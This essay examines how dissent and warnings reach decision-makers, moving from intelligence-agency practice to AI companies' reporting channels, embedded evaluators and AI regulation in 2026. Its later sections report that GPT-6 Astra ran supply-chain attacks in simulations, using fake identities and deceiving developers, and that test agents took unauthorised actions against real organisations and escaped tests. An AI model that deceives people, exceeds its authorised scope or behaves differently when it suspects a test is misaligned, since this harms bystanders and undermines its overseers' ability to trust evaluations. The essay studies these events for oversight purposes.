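American intelligence agencies have long been able to record their disagreement with an estimate, traditionally in a footnote. In 1960 the agencies could not agree on how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, so the estimate gave competing projections. The lowest, from the army and navy, was still far too high but was the closest to the truth. Giving only an average would have hidden the two services' doubts about the "missile gap".

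A footnote lets an agency disagree without blocking the report, and it creates a record that investigators can later check. It mainly keeps a finding from being dropped when the report is summarized for senior officials, but those officials may still not read it. The State Department's dissent on Iraq appeared in the October 2002 intelligence estimate. In July 2003, a White House official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the whole document and "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document."

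Later estimates have tended to put important disagreements in the main text. AI developers could do the same in the summary that goes to the chief executive. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group decides for the group. A two-sentence minority view would take little time to write, and the chief executive would learn from it that the experts were divided.

### The ombudsman and the analytic standards

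Robert Gates created the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation in 1992, after accusations that he had slanted intelligence nearly kept him from becoming director. An analyst who believes someone has slanted a report can complain to the ombudsman, who investigates and advises the agency's leaders but cannot change the report.

The ombudsman heard complaints before the Iraq war, but his work did not prevent the mistaken estimate. He later told Senate investigators that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq intelligence was harder than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency. His evidence is more informative than the committee's finding that no one had tried to pressure analysts, because he had asked analysts about the atmosphere as well as direct orders.

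In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman for all the US intelligence agencies, reported on their analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some analysts had been reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies. He also found that officials had delayed or distorted some analysis about Russia. An ombudsman can find bias in opposite directions, which makes the office harder to dismiss as partisan. But Zulauf reported two months after the election, too late for anyone to use the corrected analysis to protect it.

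The analytic standards that followed the 2004 intelligence reform are meant to catch problems earlier. Besides setting the scale of probability words, they require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate assumptions from evidence, and consider alternative explanations. Reviewers grade a selection of finished reports against these rules. The standards should help mainly with interpretation, because readers can see which assumptions support a conclusion.

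There is less evidence that they make conclusions more accurate. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, found that the agencies had done little to test whether the structured techniques they taught improved analysts' work. A report can meet every standard and be wrong, especially if its author lists alternatives only to satisfy a reviewer. AI developers who adopt similar rules for system cards should record how often their predictions are right, which the intelligence agencies have been slow to do.

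### An officer whose only job is to warn

From the late 1970s until 2011, the United States had a national intelligence officer for warning. This officer looked for signs of an attack or a crisis across all the regions and subjects that other senior analysts covered separately. The post was meant to ensure that someone would pass on a warning even if the regional experts thought the threat was unlikely.

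The best-known warning from the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning was accurate but did not persuade senior officials. On 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, who then held the post, warned that Iraq was nearly ready to occupy much of Kuwait, and he put the chance of military action at more than 60%. On 1 August he warned that an attack was imminent, and Iraq invaded the next day. Allen had given a probability, a target and a week's notice, which is more than most of the warnings in this history provided. But senior officials were more convinced by Arab leaders, who had assured Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

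James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished the post in 2011. The usual argument for abolishing it is that warning is every analyst's job and a separate officer gives the others an excuse to neglect it. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who have written a history of strategic warning, argue that warning is a specialised skill that ordinary analysts have little time to practise. Schelling's remark about dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling supports their view. But an officer rewarded only for warning will raise many false alarms, and Allen's experience shows that even a good warning needs a receptive reader.

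### Raising concerns inside an AI company

AI developers rely more on channels that any employee can use than on appointed dissenters. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can choose who receives a report, and at least one of the recipients is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board also receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not.

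AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The channel does seem open to outside research partners and evaluators as well as employees, which is useful because these outsiders may be the first to notice that a summary has misrepresented their results.

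The February 2026 policy change narrowed this channel, although the channel's own rules stayed the same. Under the old policy, an employee could have reported that Anthropic was continuing to train a model without the required safeguards. Anthropic now makes fewer promises, so employees have fewer breaches to report. In July it also stopped giving the fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees still receive them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that a growing company needs to protect very sensitive information. That is sensible, but fewer people can now check the full evidence.

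OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024, including a hotline for anonymous reports. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to keep the people who use it informed. None of this shows whether the channels work. Anthropic does not promise to publish the number of reports it receives, and a low number could mean either that employees have few concerns or that they are afraid to report them.

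The known cases mostly involve people who bypassed formal channels. An employee took an OpenAI director aside after a meeting to tell her about the test in India. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo about weak security. He said the company reprimanded him for the memo and later cited it when dismissing him in 2024. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his concerns. Either way, colleagues who heard his account would have had a reason to keep quiet.

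On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. Resigning can draw much more attention to a warning, but it also removes a sincere dissenter from the next release meeting.

In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta tried a safer method by signing an open letter that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and several other leaders also signed, so signing carried unusually little risk. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories listed by 28 July withheld their names. They may have had many reasons, but developers should not assume that employees will speak freely just because their chief executive agrees with them.

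### How the designs compare

The table shows which step each design protects best. The evidence for the warning officer and the internal channels is especially limited because it comes from a few cases that happened to become public.

| Design | Step it mainly protects | Best evidence | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Acting | Anthropic built strong jailbreak filters because its policy required them | The company rewrites the rule, or avoids declaring that a model has crossed the line |
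| Appointed devil's advocate | Interpreting | Business students made better recommendations with one than by seeking consensus | Readers treat the dissent as a routine exercise |
| Sincere dissent | Interpreting and believing | Nemeth's groups produced more and better ideas | People with doubts stay silent or leave |
| Dissenting footnote | Passing upward | The lowest missile projection of 1960 was the most accurate | The decision-maker does not read it |
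| Ombudsman | Interpreting | Zulauf found bias in opposite directions in 2020 | The investigation ends after the decision |
| Analytic standards | Interpreting | They make assumptions and uncertainty visible, but their effect on accuracy is largely untested | Analysts follow the form and keep the mistaken belief |
| Warning officer | Passing upward | Allen warned of the invasion of Kuwait a week ahead | Leaders trust a more reassuring source |
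| Internal channel for concerns | Passing upward | Few documented uses | It covers only broken rules, or employees fear retaliation |

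## What changes when outsiders hold the findings?

A company can dismiss an employee who raises a concern, dissolve a safety team or leave a dissent out of a summary. It has less control over an outside evaluator, who keeps the finding and may be free to publish it. How much this helps depends on whether the evaluator has access to the company's models and records, enough time before a release, freedom to publish, and authority over the decision. During 2026 outsiders gained a good deal of access and some freedom to publish, but very little authority.

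The terms had been much weaker a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without guardrails, and read the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, so readers could not tell whether the approval process had made the text more reassuring.

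### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun. The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

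*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Developers can still redact much of the evidence behind an outside evaluator's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The assessment reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose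 that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms make it hard for Anthropic to hide an alarming conclusion, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. That matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently if they could see it.

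### Who reviews the Risk Reports?

METR also reviewed part of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

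Karnofsky's account of the old policy suggests that a company has an interest in how it answers that question. METR had no product to launch, and it saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. Its disagreement is some evidence that close access had not led it to simply adopt the company's view.

The review came out almost four months after the date it assessed. METR may have told Anthropic its view earlier, but the public could not use the review to question how the company was using those models over the summer. An outside review of a Risk Report is therefore better suited to correcting the next assessment than to delaying a launch.

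Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. The choice of reviewers can largely determine the result, as with Team B. Anthropic still proposes the names, so the Trust can reject a friendly reviewer more easily than it can bring in a sceptical one.

If a review is alarming, the Trust generally cannot order the company to stop. The Trust could help replace the directors, but that would take too long to affect a launch two weeks away.

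### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses their internal workings), each with a defined task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
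|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks on site |
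| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo has published its terms in more detail, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

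The most restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but people often reveal pressure on a finding only in private. Under these terms, an assessor who heard an admission like Colonel Hawkins's about the enemy count in Vietnam could not publish it without OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof.

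NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, although he considered all four organisations good choices and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. The terms do fall short of the promise, because METR's first study covers one training run and METR has no general right to examine others, even if the main problem lies in one of them.

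OpenAI's programme gets the timing mostly right, because the initial assessments focus on training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before launch could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check those. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the break-in supports it.

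Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Nothing published gives any of the four assessors the power to delay or stop a release.

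### What the UK institute found in GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can publish findings under its own name, but it depends on developers for early access to their models. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra produced the best recent example of an outside finding that was public, specific and unwelcome.

After the incidents of July 2026, AISI tested whether Astra would attack bystanders when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how it looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the websites and people Astra appeared to encounter, so nothing Astra did affected the real world. AISI turned off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity to see what Astra would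 attempt without them.

Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

Published figures for how often this happened vary. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, posted by the software security company Socket on 4 September, gives 60 of 499 simulations (12%), falling to 2 of 500 when the testers prohibited internet access. Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* gives a much higher rate. The two figures probably come from different scenarios or ways of counting, so neither is a general rate for Astra. The drop to 2 in 500 may be the most useful result for customers, because it suggests that a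 clear prohibition prevents most of this behaviour.

OpenAI had reason to know about the problem when it launched Astra on 3 September. AISI had run its tests before the release, and Socket was discussing the results a day later. Yet in its seven-point launch overview, OpenAI described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope, without mentioning the simulated attacks.

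OpenAI had evidence for its claim. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for Sol. In workplace tests designed to provoke mistakes, 3.4% of Astra's attempts had harmful or unauthorised outcomes, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. Astra may well behave better than Sol in most situations and worse in the one AISI examined. The overview would have been more accurate with that exception included, and its omission shows why it helps if someone outside the company can publish such findings.

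Astra often appeared to realise that it was in a simulation, which seriously limits the tests because it might have behaved differently with real targets. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, replied that the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even "targets it stated were real".

AISI published its full report on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. On the same day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed this decision to its own tests of that model. It did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra, and on 29 September it updated that model's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. AISI's report may have influenced OpenAI in other ways, but it did not visibly reduce what GPT-6 Astra was allowed to do.

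AISI seems to have kept its access after publishing an unwelcome finding. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests of OpenAI's newest model with its cyber safeguards disabled. Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network in which the designers had left no deliberate weakness. AISI's continued access is reassuring about one developer and one institute, but another company could respond to criticism by refusing access.

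The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI said the US government had asked for no changes to Astra. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the American testers missed what AISI found, considered it unimportant, or examined something else.

### What does the law add?

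The main European and American rules now require developers to disclose more, but none requires them to get permission before releasing a model.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Testing | Yes, often with outside evaluators | No set tests, but developers must follow their own frameworks | Similar to California |
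| Disclosure | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | Public report at release | Similar to California |
| Reasons for release | Yes, to the AI Office | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for staff who work on severe risks | None of its own |
| Power to block a release | No advance approval, but the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal | No | No |

The EU's rules go furthest. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

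A company that signs the code's safety chapter must normally send the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. Officials can therefore see reasoning that executives would otherwise keep to themselves, though the public may get only a summary. The code also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

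The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can test a model itself, ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come closest to outside authority over a release. But the company first decides whether to release the model, and the Commission would usually act after customers already had it.

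California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general can seek fines, but the law doesn't let anyone order the company to delay a release.

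The companies' own reporting channels mainly cover broken rules, but SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company is following its framework. They can report directly to the attorney general. Because the law protects a developer's employees, it probably does not cover an embedded assessor who works for METR.

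The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees will have to rely on New York's general whistleblower protections.

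*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. California created an official designation for such bodies in September 2026 but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months. Developers now release several major models a year, so an audit on a fixed schedule may describe a model that customers have been using for months.

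### Independent in name, dependent in practice

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation can look independent while the developer controls most of it. Developers hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need, so they can largely dictate what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. A company that invites evaluators in can restrict what they report, and evaluators paid by the company have a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding evaluators will make these terms seem normal.

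The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic fit much of this description. Each company chose its assessors and negotiated what they could see and publish. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one way for developers to control it, but they still give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. This is the most independent arrangement, but it is possible only once a model is available, which is too late to affect the first release.

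The argument is weaker as a prediction of what evaluators will conclude. METR disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold, and AISI reported that Astra attacked more often than its predecessor. Developers' terms seem to have limited what evaluators could investigate and what evidence was published more than they affected the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or provide independent evaluation, so they have a stake in how this market develops.

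### Should an outsider be able to stop a release?

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson argued that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He wrote that a company has a financial interest in having the best model on the market, and that its rivals might be less careful. This argument applies even if executives are honest. In the earlier illustration, a developer that would bear 4% of the harm had good commercial reasons to release a model even though society would have been better off waiting. Giving evaluators better access would not change those incentives.

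One objection is that few outsiders know enough to make deployment decisions. Even a well-funded institute can misjudge these systems. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI needed better containment, but the incident isn't a strong reason to leave deployment decisions to developers, whose own agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies.

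A better objection is that if a regulator had to approve every model, customers would have to wait even for harmless ones, and defenders would have to wait for tools that find flaws in their software. The regulator would also face more blame for approving a dangerous model than for holding back a safe one, which could make it too cautious. Requiring approval only for models near a capability threshold would reduce the burden, but it would give developers another reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached one.

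Outsiders can also become too close to the company they are supposed to check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. The last criticism is the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour.

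However, legal authority doesn't guarantee independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to examine why its supervisors had not done more. He found that they often deferred to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. METR's social ties could therefore remain a problem even if a law gave it the power to block a release.

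A government evaluator is less dependent on the developer but more exposed to political pressure. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title. Its new duties included opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. An agency that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to announce that the industry's best product is unsafe. Leadership can also change quickly. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get a new director. Officials could also use a safety review to punish a company they disliked.

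This kind of interference would be harder if one body tested a model and another had the power to stop it. The testers could publish their finding before the decision, which AISI did not fully manage to do for Astra, and the deciding body would have to explain any departure from it. Ministers could still overrule the testers, but they would have to do it in public.
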